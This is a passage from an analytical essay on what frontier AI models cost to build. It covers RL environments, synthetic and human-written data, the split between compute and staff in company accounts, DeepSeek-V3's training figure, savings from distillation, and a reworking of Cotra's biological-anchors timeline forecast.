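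Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers about prices. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. An exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of the $20,000 website copies, which would cost between $4 million and $18 million in total. It also reports that developers reuse such environments for later models.

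The computation spent on a task can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. They conclude that paying only $100 for the task would be a false economy, because a badly made task wastes the computation. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it benefits if developers believe this. The $15 is also a retail price. Going by the figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the five runs would cost $360. The retail price is the right one only if the developer could otherwise have sold the computation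 to customers, which is plausible while chips are scarce.

Even so, environments cost far less in total than computation. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, and compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026.

### Synthetic data

The cost of synthetic data comes from the computation needed to generate it. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training, or roughly 6 × 10^10 for Kimi K2. Generating a trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs around $140,000 at the rental prices and utilization used earlier. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so the real cost would be higher. Buying the same number of tokens at the retail price of $15 per million would cost $15 million. Paying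 people to type that much text at the very low wages that Kandpal and Raffel assume would cost about $1.6 billion.

Synthetic text is cheap, but it doesn't fully replace human writing. The model that writes it had to learn from other data, and a program can't add information about the world that isn't in its weights, its instructions or anything else it reads. Computation can still be used to search. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times, and a grader can keep the successful attempts. Barber and Denain report that developers already use successful attempts from environments as training examples. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas consider computation a partial substitute for data, but say that nobody has measured how easily one replaces the other.

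An estimate that already includes research compute shouldn't list synthetic data again as a data expense.

### What the text would have cost to write

Kandpal and Raffel ask what language-model datasets would cost if developers had to pay people to write them from scratch. They studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and chose low values on purpose. Their writers produce 30 words a minute, with practically no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. The cost is

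cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

which is about 0.2 cents a word. A novel costs $150. The Encyclopaedia Britannica, with 40 million words, costs $85,560, whereas its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

Even at these wages, the text costs more than the training for every model in the sample. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio is 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000, above that range, for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. The same formula gives about $25 billion for Kimi K2's dataset, roughly 3,700 times the estimated cost of its training run. Writing that dataset would take more than 3 million people a year.

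This figure is a replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to produce the dataset again. No one paid this to build AI, because people wrote the text for their own reasons, and employers, readers and advertisers had often already paid for it. The figure also doesn't measure what the text is worth to a developer, who might decide not to build the model at that price.

The ratio also depends on which expenses count as training costs. Kandpal and Raffel follow the method of Cottier and colleagues, which includes the final training run and, for some models, salaries. If GPT-4's text cost 300 times as much as its $40 million final run, the text would have cost $12 billion. That is about 130 times the $90 million hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development. Developers can also reuse a dataset for many models, but not the computation used in a training run.

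The method also has a gap. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of an equally useful dataset but calculate the cost of an equally long one. Developers use trillions of words partly because the words are free. If they had to pay, they would buy fewer and choose them better. The paper cites a finding that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, which alone could cut the bill by three quarters. But useful text takes thought to write, and the Britannica example suggests that paying for it could raise the bill several hundredfold.

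Other objections concern what developers owe to writers. Kandpal and Raffel describe a software engineer who learns from a blog post, speeds up her company's products and earns a promotion. Few people would say that she owes the blogger money, and one can argue that a model learns in the same way. They also acknowledge that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train large models. In their comparison of ten developers, the cost of the dataset exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight and all of it for three. These arguments about who should pay don't change how much labour went into the text.

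### A developer without the internet

Suppose a developer can rent today's chips but lives in a world where nobody ever built the internet. This combination is artificial because, as MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues, cheap computers made so much digital text possible. The essay estimates that the computation for a frontier model of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $105 million, assuming chips rent for $1.50 an hour and run at 40% utilization. The less favourable assumptions used earlier give $220 million. The essay calls the human labour behind the internet's text "incredibly costly" without estimating it, but Kandpal and Raffel's method can supply a rough figure.

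| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One training run of 10^26 FLOP | $105–220 million |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2026, as projected | $19 billion |
| Kimi K2's dataset, each word used four times | $6 billion |
| Kimi K2's dataset, full length | $25 billion |
| The same length at Britannica's cost per word | $9 trillion |

Data would cost far more than computation for a single training run, even in the cheapest case, but the gap is much smaller for a whole research programme. A full-length dataset written at minimum wage would cost somewhat more than one year of OpenAI's research compute, and less than two. The developer would pay for computation every year but could keep the text, so computation could become the larger expense within a few years at minimum wage, though never at Britannica's cost per word.

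The developer could save money by starting with library books. But if the 482,460 books on the Anthropic settlement list average 70,000 words, they contain only about 34 billion words, or 0.3% of K2's dataset. Matching that dataset would take about 170 million books of that length. A better plan might be to train a modest model on the available books, use it to generate more text, and pay people mainly for tasks and corrections, though nobody knows how capable a model could become that way.

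Developers could also share the text. If ten of them split the $25 billion, each would pay $2.5 billion and get the whole dataset, but they would still need ten sets of chips to train at the same time.

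## What developers spend their money on

AI developers get most of their training text for little or nothing, so they spend most of their money on computation and staff. Their accounts record computation as hardware or cloud services, whatever its purpose. A company that uses a billion dollars' worth of computing time to test ideas for a better training program will therefore appear to have spent a billion dollars on hardware.

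### Staff and hardware in four early models

Cottier and colleagues made some of the first detailed estimates of how much staff add to the cost of a frontier model. They chose four models released between 2020 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3. For each model, they added the costs of energy and amortized hardware to the pay of researchers, engineers and managers.

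Part of that pay is equity, meaning shares in the company. Equity costs no cash, but it gives part of the business to employees, so the paper reports the breakdown both ways:

| Part of development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

GPT-4's hardware cost of $90 million would therefore imply a total of $140 million to $190 million with equity.

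The staff figures are rough because nobody outside these companies knows how much time each person spent on a model. For every model except Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed that the people credited on the research paper spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on it, with a median of 20%. They put median pay at $330,000 a year, including equity, taxes and benefits. GPT-4 had 284 credited contributors. At 20% each, they equal 57 full-time staff and cost about $19 million a year. At an average of 80%, they would have cost $75 million a year.

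Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, which Cottier and colleagues consider unusual. Google's own TPUs cost it less than bought accelerators would, so hardware is a small part of the total. The model also has 941 listed contributors, though Cottier and colleagues assigned 428 of them a median of only about 1% of a full-time job and think even that may be too high.

Staff's share of the cost barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the amortized hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of contributors from 25 to 284. Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating this pattern to later models.

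### Company accounts in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Epoch AI broke down the company-wide 2025 spending of Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the percentages are shares of each company's total.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
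| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with everything else | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Everything else | in the row above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |

Compute cost more than everything else combined at all three companies. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* adds that compute was probably OpenAI's largest expense too, but leaves the company out because reports about its finances are less clear.

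The totals include pay in shares but exclude financing costs and changes in the paper value of the companies' financial liabilities. Those changes can be enormous, though they aren't spending on chips or researchers. Of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026, $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

The Chinese figures come from documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are weaker because they rest on a December 2025 press report in The Information about the company's "optimistic" projections for the year. Epoch AI added the projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total spending. The same report gave $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue,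 or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers. The figure for staff and everything else is the remainder, so an error in any of the other numbers would affect it too.

Anthropic's later filing supports Epoch AI's figure of $6.8 billion for compute in 2025. According to Sacra, the filing shows $4.38 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of that year, or about $1.5 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's figure would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible because Sacra's figures imply about $3.4 billion for the quarter after it. The filing doesn't confirm how the spending was split between research and serving customers.

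To compare these companies with the four early models, we have to exclude sales, marketing and the cost of serving customers. Staff then account for 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. Both figures include employees who do no research, so the share for research staff is lower. Cottier and colleagues' range for the early models starts at 29% when equity is included. The difference isn't large, given how uncertain the older estimates are, but it suggests that research had not become more labour-intensive by 2025.

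Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Sacra puts the quarterly figure at $9.863 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion, of which compute made up 56%. Compute's share would have been 64% without about $2 billion of charges for the donation programme.

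Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of that quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Even if each cost $2 million a year, they would account for only 15% of operating costs. Headcount had grown by about 170% in twelve months, while compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months were 329% higher than a year earlier. Some of the cost increase reflects the high price of short-term capacity.

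Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a rental agreement, recorded in SpaceX's prospectus, that costs $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters until May 2029. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter for a single supplier.

A company's compute spending can grow while the share that goes to research shrinks. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving its own customers, so research took almost three quarters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the two were roughly equal in 2025 and that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research takes the $19 billion projected earlier, its share will be 38%. These figures come from different dates and sources, so only the decline in research's share is reliable, not its size. Research compute still grew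 in dollars every year.

### What research compute pays for

As Denain and Wu found, final training runs take only a small part of research compute. Their estimates cover these periods and amounts:

| Company and spending period | Research compute | Share of final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
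| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The companies don't publish the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it with their rental formula. Because developers pay for training some months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models that came out one quarter later.

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI depends partly on an assumption. Press reports, based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall to 8%. The documents also predate the last quarter of 2024, so their figures for that quarter are projections.

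A single model, GPT-4.5, accounts for most of OpenAI's final-run spending. Epoch AI assumed that it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run would cost $130 million with every input at the bottom of its range and $1.2 billion with every input at the top. Even the higher figure is about a quarter of the $5 billion, so it is fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI spent most of its research compute on something else.

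The figures for the Chinese companies have other problems. Much of MiniMax's final-run spending went to Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the Hailuo experiments. Epoch AI's two accounts of MiniMax's spending also conflict. The breakdown of company spending gives $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the same period plus the previous quarter. If that earlier quarter cost as much as the average of the other three, the share of final runs would be 17% instead of 22.6%. Z.ai's total includes fees to outside providers but not the cost of its own equipment, so its true share is probably below the reported 12.3%.

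Much of the rest of the research compute pays for finding out what works, so we can classify OpenAI's $5 billion in two ways:

| | Hardware | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|
| By what OpenAI bought | $5 billion | almost nothing |
| By what it was for | about $0.5 billion | up to $4.5 billion |

OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so nearly all of the $5 billion went to renting other companies' hardware. Only the money for the final runs was spent executing an algorithm that OpenAI had already settled on. The remaining $4.5 billion is an upper limit on spending on the search for algorithms, because some of it went to synthetic data and some may have gone to full-sized runs whose results OpenAI decided not to release. Nobody has published a more detailed breakdown. Researchers' salaries, which are not in the $5 billion, would also count mostly as spending on the search.

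Neither row is wrong, since the cost of an experimental programme is a product:

cost = number of experiments × computation per experiment × price of computation

If chip-hours had cost half as much, OpenAI would have saved $2.5 billion. If it had known enough to skip half of the work outside its final runs, it would have saved $2.25 billion. Both together would have saved $3.6 billion, which is less than the sum because the skipped experiments would also have been cheaper. The $4.5 billion spent outside the final runs is the price of a chip-hour multiplied by the number of chip-hours used, so it can't meaningfully be split into a percentage due to hardware and a percentage due to algorithms. Solomonoff's estimate of search cost combines the two factors in the same way, dividing the cost of one test by the probability of having guessed right.

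Spending on the search can rise while final runs shrink. OpenAI used less computation for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computation in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An estimate based only on the final runs would have suggested that OpenAI's models were getting cheaper to develop.

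### The older estimate of experiment costs

Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments took a much smaller share of computation. They estimated that total computation for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The final run would then be 25% to 83% of the total, most likely 45%. Denain and Wu's shares correspond to multiples of 10.4 for OpenAI, 4.4 for MiniMax and 8.1 for Z.ai, all above the older range.

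Some evidence supported the assumption. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. A study of Meta's AI systems found one unit of experimentation for every two of training, which makes the total 1.5 times the amount for training alone. The final run of BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, used 37% of the project's energy, so the whole project used 2.7 times as much as that run. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 describes smaller versions that together took at least 14% as much computation as the main model, but Cottier and colleagues point out that this figure omits failures and other experiments.

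These factors count only the computation that went into one named model, whereas Denain and Wu's shares are based on a company's yearly total, which also includes research for future models, failed projects and studies not tied to a particular model. Cottier and colleagues also scaled up chip-hours, while Denain and Wu divided an estimated rental cost by a company's reported spending, which may include charges for idle machines. Developers may also run more experiments than they did in 2022, but the two sets of figures can't show how much of the difference is due to that.

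The choice of factor strongly affects the staff share. Suppose that staff made up a third of the cost of GPT-4 and computation the rest. If total computation had been 10 times that of the final run instead of 2.2 times, it would have cost about $400 million instead of $90 million, and the same staff would have made up about a tenth of the total cost. That share is too low, because the extra experiments would have needed more people to design and run them. Company accounts avoid this problem by including everyone on the payroll.

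### How little of the money reaches the chip factory

Making the accelerators accounts for around 7% of a data centre's yearly cost, and an even smaller share of developers' total spending. For frontier models up to the end of 2023, accelerators made up an average of 44% of the amortized hardware and energy cost of the final training run. The rest of the server, including the seller's markup, made up 29%, the network joining the servers 17%, and energy 9%.

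Judging by the B200, a chip costs roughly a fifth of its price to produce. Accelerators make up 44% of spending on hardware and energy, so producing them accounts for about 9% of that spending. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four early models, and hardware and energy for the remaining 51% to 71%. Producing the accelerators therefore accounts for about 4% to 6% of the total development cost.

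This calculation mixes generations of chips. The 44% comes from models trained on hardware that went on sale before 2024, and Cottier and colleagues worked out the cost of the server around each chip from three older Nvidia products, the P100, V100 and A100. The one-fifth figure for manufacturing comes from the Blackwell generation, which has far more memory. Cottier and colleagues give an estimate of about $5,300 for manufacturing an H100, the main Nvidia chip before Blackwell. That would also be a fifth of the price if an H100 sold for around $27,000, so the mismatch probably doesn't change the result much.

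A similar calculation for Anthropic in 2026 gives an even smaller share. Out of every $100 of operating costs in the third quarter, $56 went on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. If cloud companies rented out their machines at cost, about $34 of the $56 would pay for servers. A server costs 1.64 times as much as its chips, so about $20 of the $34 would pay for accelerators, and less than $4 of that would cover production. Cloud companies also want a profit, so the true figure is lower.

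### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known claim of a cheap frontier model comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives a training cost of about $5.6 million, which is 2.8 million H800 chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster.

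The $5.6 million figure for V3 is believable for what it covers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a later model that DeepSeek built on V3, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By Denain and Wu's conversion, renting that much computation costs between $5 million and $22 million, so the V3 figure is at the low end of the range. DeepSeek's engineers may also have used their chips more efficiently than most.

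The final training run of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a fairer comparison for V3's cost than OpenAI's budget. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's run used 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2.2 million per 10^24 FLOP, it would have cost $22 million to $110 million, or about 4 to 20 times as much as V3. The $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 is about 900 times V3's cost, but it paid for a year of experiments and several models.

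DeepSeek's figure leaves out other development costs. If its final run took the same share of research compute as at the three companies above, its total spending on research compute would be between $25 million and $58 million. MiniMax and Z.ai's spending on staff equals 34% to 39% of their spending on research compute, and adding staff at that rate would bring DeepSeek's range to $33 million to $80 million. This estimate is rough because those shares come from whole companies and DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments. Still, it shows that an accurate figure for a final run can understate the cost of developing a model by a factor of ten.

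### What followers save

DeepSeek could also learn from what other companies had done. A follower can read published research, hire people who know the leader's methods, or concentrate on something because it has been shown to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training computation. Epoch AI's guess for o1 is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but it calls the o1 figure speculative.

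A follower can also copy some of what the leader's model has learned. It sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and they would cost $60,000 at a retail price of $15 per million tokens. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI thinks these may have come to 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million at the same price, or about 1% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute.

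Models trained on the original model's output acquire much of its ability, but smaller models acquire less. DeepSeek trained several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on R1's output. The table shows their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
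|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, distillation gave the same performance as hundreds of times more pre-training would have, or at least "multiple orders of magnitude" more by Epoch AI's account. On GPQA, the saving was several-fold. This difference suggests that the savings depend heavily on what the developer measures. There is little evidence from a broader range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI guesses that, overall, distillation can reduce computation several-fold.

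The paper argues that this is probably not enough for followers to catch up with companies that have ten times as much computation. Distilled models may do well mainly on the tests that their developers had in mind. The leaders can keep their strongest models to themselves, and a follower that wants a good reasoning model probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. The leaders also get ideas from the followers. They read the followers' papers, especially when the followers release their models openly, and can hire away their researchers. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

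Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, and takes this as a sign that imitation doesn't remove the need for experiments. This is true, but the share of spending that goes to experiments is a poor measure of what a follower saves. A company that needed only a tenth as many experiments, and trained a model a tenth of the size, would spend the same share on experiments as the leader but much less money. OpenAI spent 41 times as much as MiniMax, and 24 times as much as Z.ai, on research compute outside final runs. Imitation doesn't account for all of that gap, since OpenAI was also building stronger models and more of them. To measure the saving properly, we would need two companies that reached the same performance, one by imitation and one without it, and published their spending.

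The size of the saving also depends on the follower's goal. Epoch AI's doubts are about keeping up with the leaders, whose models keep improving. Matching an existing model is easier, because its developer has already paid for the failed experiments and the level to reach is fixed. A follower that wants to overtake the leader can still use everything the leader has found so far, but it has to pay for its own experiments to go further.

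## How forecasts turn a computing requirement into a price and a date

Company accounts show what existing models cost. To price a system that nobody has built, forecasters usually estimate how much computation its training would take, then work out when a developer could afford that much.

### The affordability formula

A system becomes affordable in the first year t for which

R ÷ A(t) ≤ S(t) ÷ P(t)

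R is the number of FLOP that training would take with the algorithms of a base year, such as 2020. A(t) is the gain from algorithmic progress since then, so if A(t) is 100, the same training takes a hundredth of the computation. S(t) is the most that any developer will spend on one training run, and P(t) is the price of a FLOP. The left side is the computation the run needs in year t, and the right side is the computation the budget buys.

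Suppose R is 10^28 and A(t) is 100. The run then needs 10^26 FLOP, which costs $220 million at the earlier price of $2.2 million per 10^24. If nobody will spend more than $50 million, the system can't be developed until better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets together provide a 4.4-fold improvement. Any combination of the three will do, because their effects multiply. Effective compute is A(t) × S(t) ÷ P(t), and the system becomes affordable when this reaches R.

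The formula covers only the final training run. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent 4 to 10 times as much on research compute as on their final runs, so a developer with only enough money for the final run can't yet pay for the experiments that lead up to it.

### Six guesses at the requirement

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows R for such a model, so she estimated it from the human brain and the processes that produced it, comparisons she calls biological anchors.

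The evolution anchor counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that over 10^16 seconds, about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each about as simple as a nematode (a tiny worm) and performing 10^4 FLOP per second. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation one brain performs by the age of 32. At 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the figure by about three orders of magnitude because models need far more experience than people do, though she calls this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, needed 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. She also excluded the lowest values because she reasoned that if a transformative model were that cheap, some company would already have built one.

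For the other four anchors, she multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second or so may be enough for guessing the next word of a text, while learning to plan a business might take years. D is the number of stretches of length H that training requires. It grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8.

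Three neural network anchors use a parameter count of about 3 × 10^14, which is typical of a network with that much computation. They differ only in the horizon, which is up to 17 minutes for the short anchor, 12 days for the medium and 32 years for the long. The genome anchor also has a horizon of years, but its parameter count is the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8.

| Anchor | FLOP required with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
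|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. The medians for the lifetime, genome and medium-horizon anchors come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, and the others come from Cotra's text.

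### Five hundred dollars a bit

The genome anchor uses the length of the human genome to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model. It counts each byte of the genome as one parameter to be trained. Evolution searched through short genomes that build large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and Cotra suggests that researchers might be able to do the same.

With a horizon of about five years, one data point takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total of 10^33 FLOP allows about 600 million data points, slightly fewer than one per parameter. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a rate discussed below, the requirement had fallen by 2026 to 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, which costs $3 trillion.

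This price depends heavily on the horizon. If an hour of experience were enough to judge a change to the model, the same bit would cost about one cent.

Doubling the length of the genome raises the computation required by only 74%, whereas in Levin's blind search one extra bit doubles it. The difference comes from assuming that gradient descent can improve all the parameters together, as it does in ordinary networks. Cotra had very little evidence that this would work for a genome-like design.

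Under the same assumption, disagreements about how much of the genome matters have a limited effect. Kurzweil's 25 megabytes for the brain would cut the computing requirement by a factor of 15, and Smith's 300 kilobytes would cut it by a factor of about 500. Even Smith's lowest figure, 6 kilobytes for the difference between humans and chimpanzees, would leave it at about 10^29 FLOP, still above the lifetime anchor. These calculations extend the 0.8 rule over a very wide range, so they are only rough estimates.

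Cotra doubts that researchers could build a genome-like model within a few years. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter at each step, while a genome-like model would perform millions. Designing one would be closer to conventional programming, and would take a detailed understanding of how the genome builds a brain or an equally good substitute.

Cotra also did a rough test with mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. Under similar assumptions, with a horizon of one hour, training a mouse-sized model to learn new skills quickly would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Companies could easily have paid that, yet no model of the time could learn a complex game in a few minutes of play. She finds it more plausible that a transformative model would be an ordinary large network, and that the genome's length only indicates how many of the model's training examples need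 to span years.

### From a requirement to a year

Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. For 2025, she assumed a $1 billion training run and a price of one dollar for 4 × 10^17 FLOP. That price was very close to the one from Denain and Wu's conversion, which gives 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

In Epoch AI's summary of the model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years after 2025 until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending doubles every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on hardware in AI forecasts, Cotra compared this limit with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which cost around 0.5% of American GDP for four years. The efficiency of algorithms doubles every two to three years and eventually levels off too.

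The genome anchor shows how these inputs produce a date. In 2025 the budget buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years since 2020, effective compute would be four times that, or 1.6 × 10^27. Reaching the anchor's 10^33 takes another 19 doublings. Cheaper computation adds 0.4 of a doubling per year, rising spending adds 0.5 and better algorithms add 0.4, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, effective compute reaches the requirement in about 15 years, in 2040, or somewhat later if any trend levels off early.

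Across all the anchors, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8% for a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the probabilities to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

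Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. It relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI to calculate that effective compute had grown 10.7 times a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6 times. (Her rates for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.5 times a year, presumably because they leave out the fast rise before then.) The actual growth came from a 3.6-fold annual increase in computation and a 3.0-fold annual improvement in algorithms, but she had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Correcting her estimate for algorithms alone raises her forecast of growth in effective compute from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year, which closes about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic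 scale.

Cotra based the number mainly on a single study of programs that classify images, and lowered it further out of caution. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She spent most of her time on the computing requirement, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

Crox also put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. The expected date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

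### What a thousandfold error changes

Suppose that spending on the largest runs keeps growing 2.4 times a year, as Cottier and colleagues measured for the years up to 2023. Hardware performance per dollar grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 1.38 times, and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows

2.4 × 1.38 × 3 ≈ 9.9 times a year

At that rate, if a system needs a thousand times more computation than forecasters thought, it becomes affordable three years later than they predicted. On any given date, it costs a thousand times what they expected, so a system forecast to cost $1 billion in 2028 would cost $1 trillion that year.

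The same contrast appears across Cotra's anchors. The dates below are simple extrapolations that assume no trend levels off, so they aren't results from her model. The last column starts from a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and algorithms that have improved threefold a year since 2020.

| Anchor | Price in 2026 | Affordable at Cotra's rates | Affordable at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $30 million | 2027 | 2025 |
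| Short horizon | $30 billion | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | $3 trillion | 2040 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | $90 trillion | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | $3 × 10^17 | 2053 | 2035 |
| Evolution | $3 × 10^20 | 2060 | 2038 |

The prices differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates in the last column all fall within 13 years. The last two dates are too early, since meeting them would require single training runs costing about $660 billion and $9 trillion. The lifetime anchor is probably too low, because developers could already afford its median in 2025 and no model has yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. This evidence isn't decisive, because such an effect would take some years to appear.

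If effective compute has to grow by D orders of magnitude and grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then
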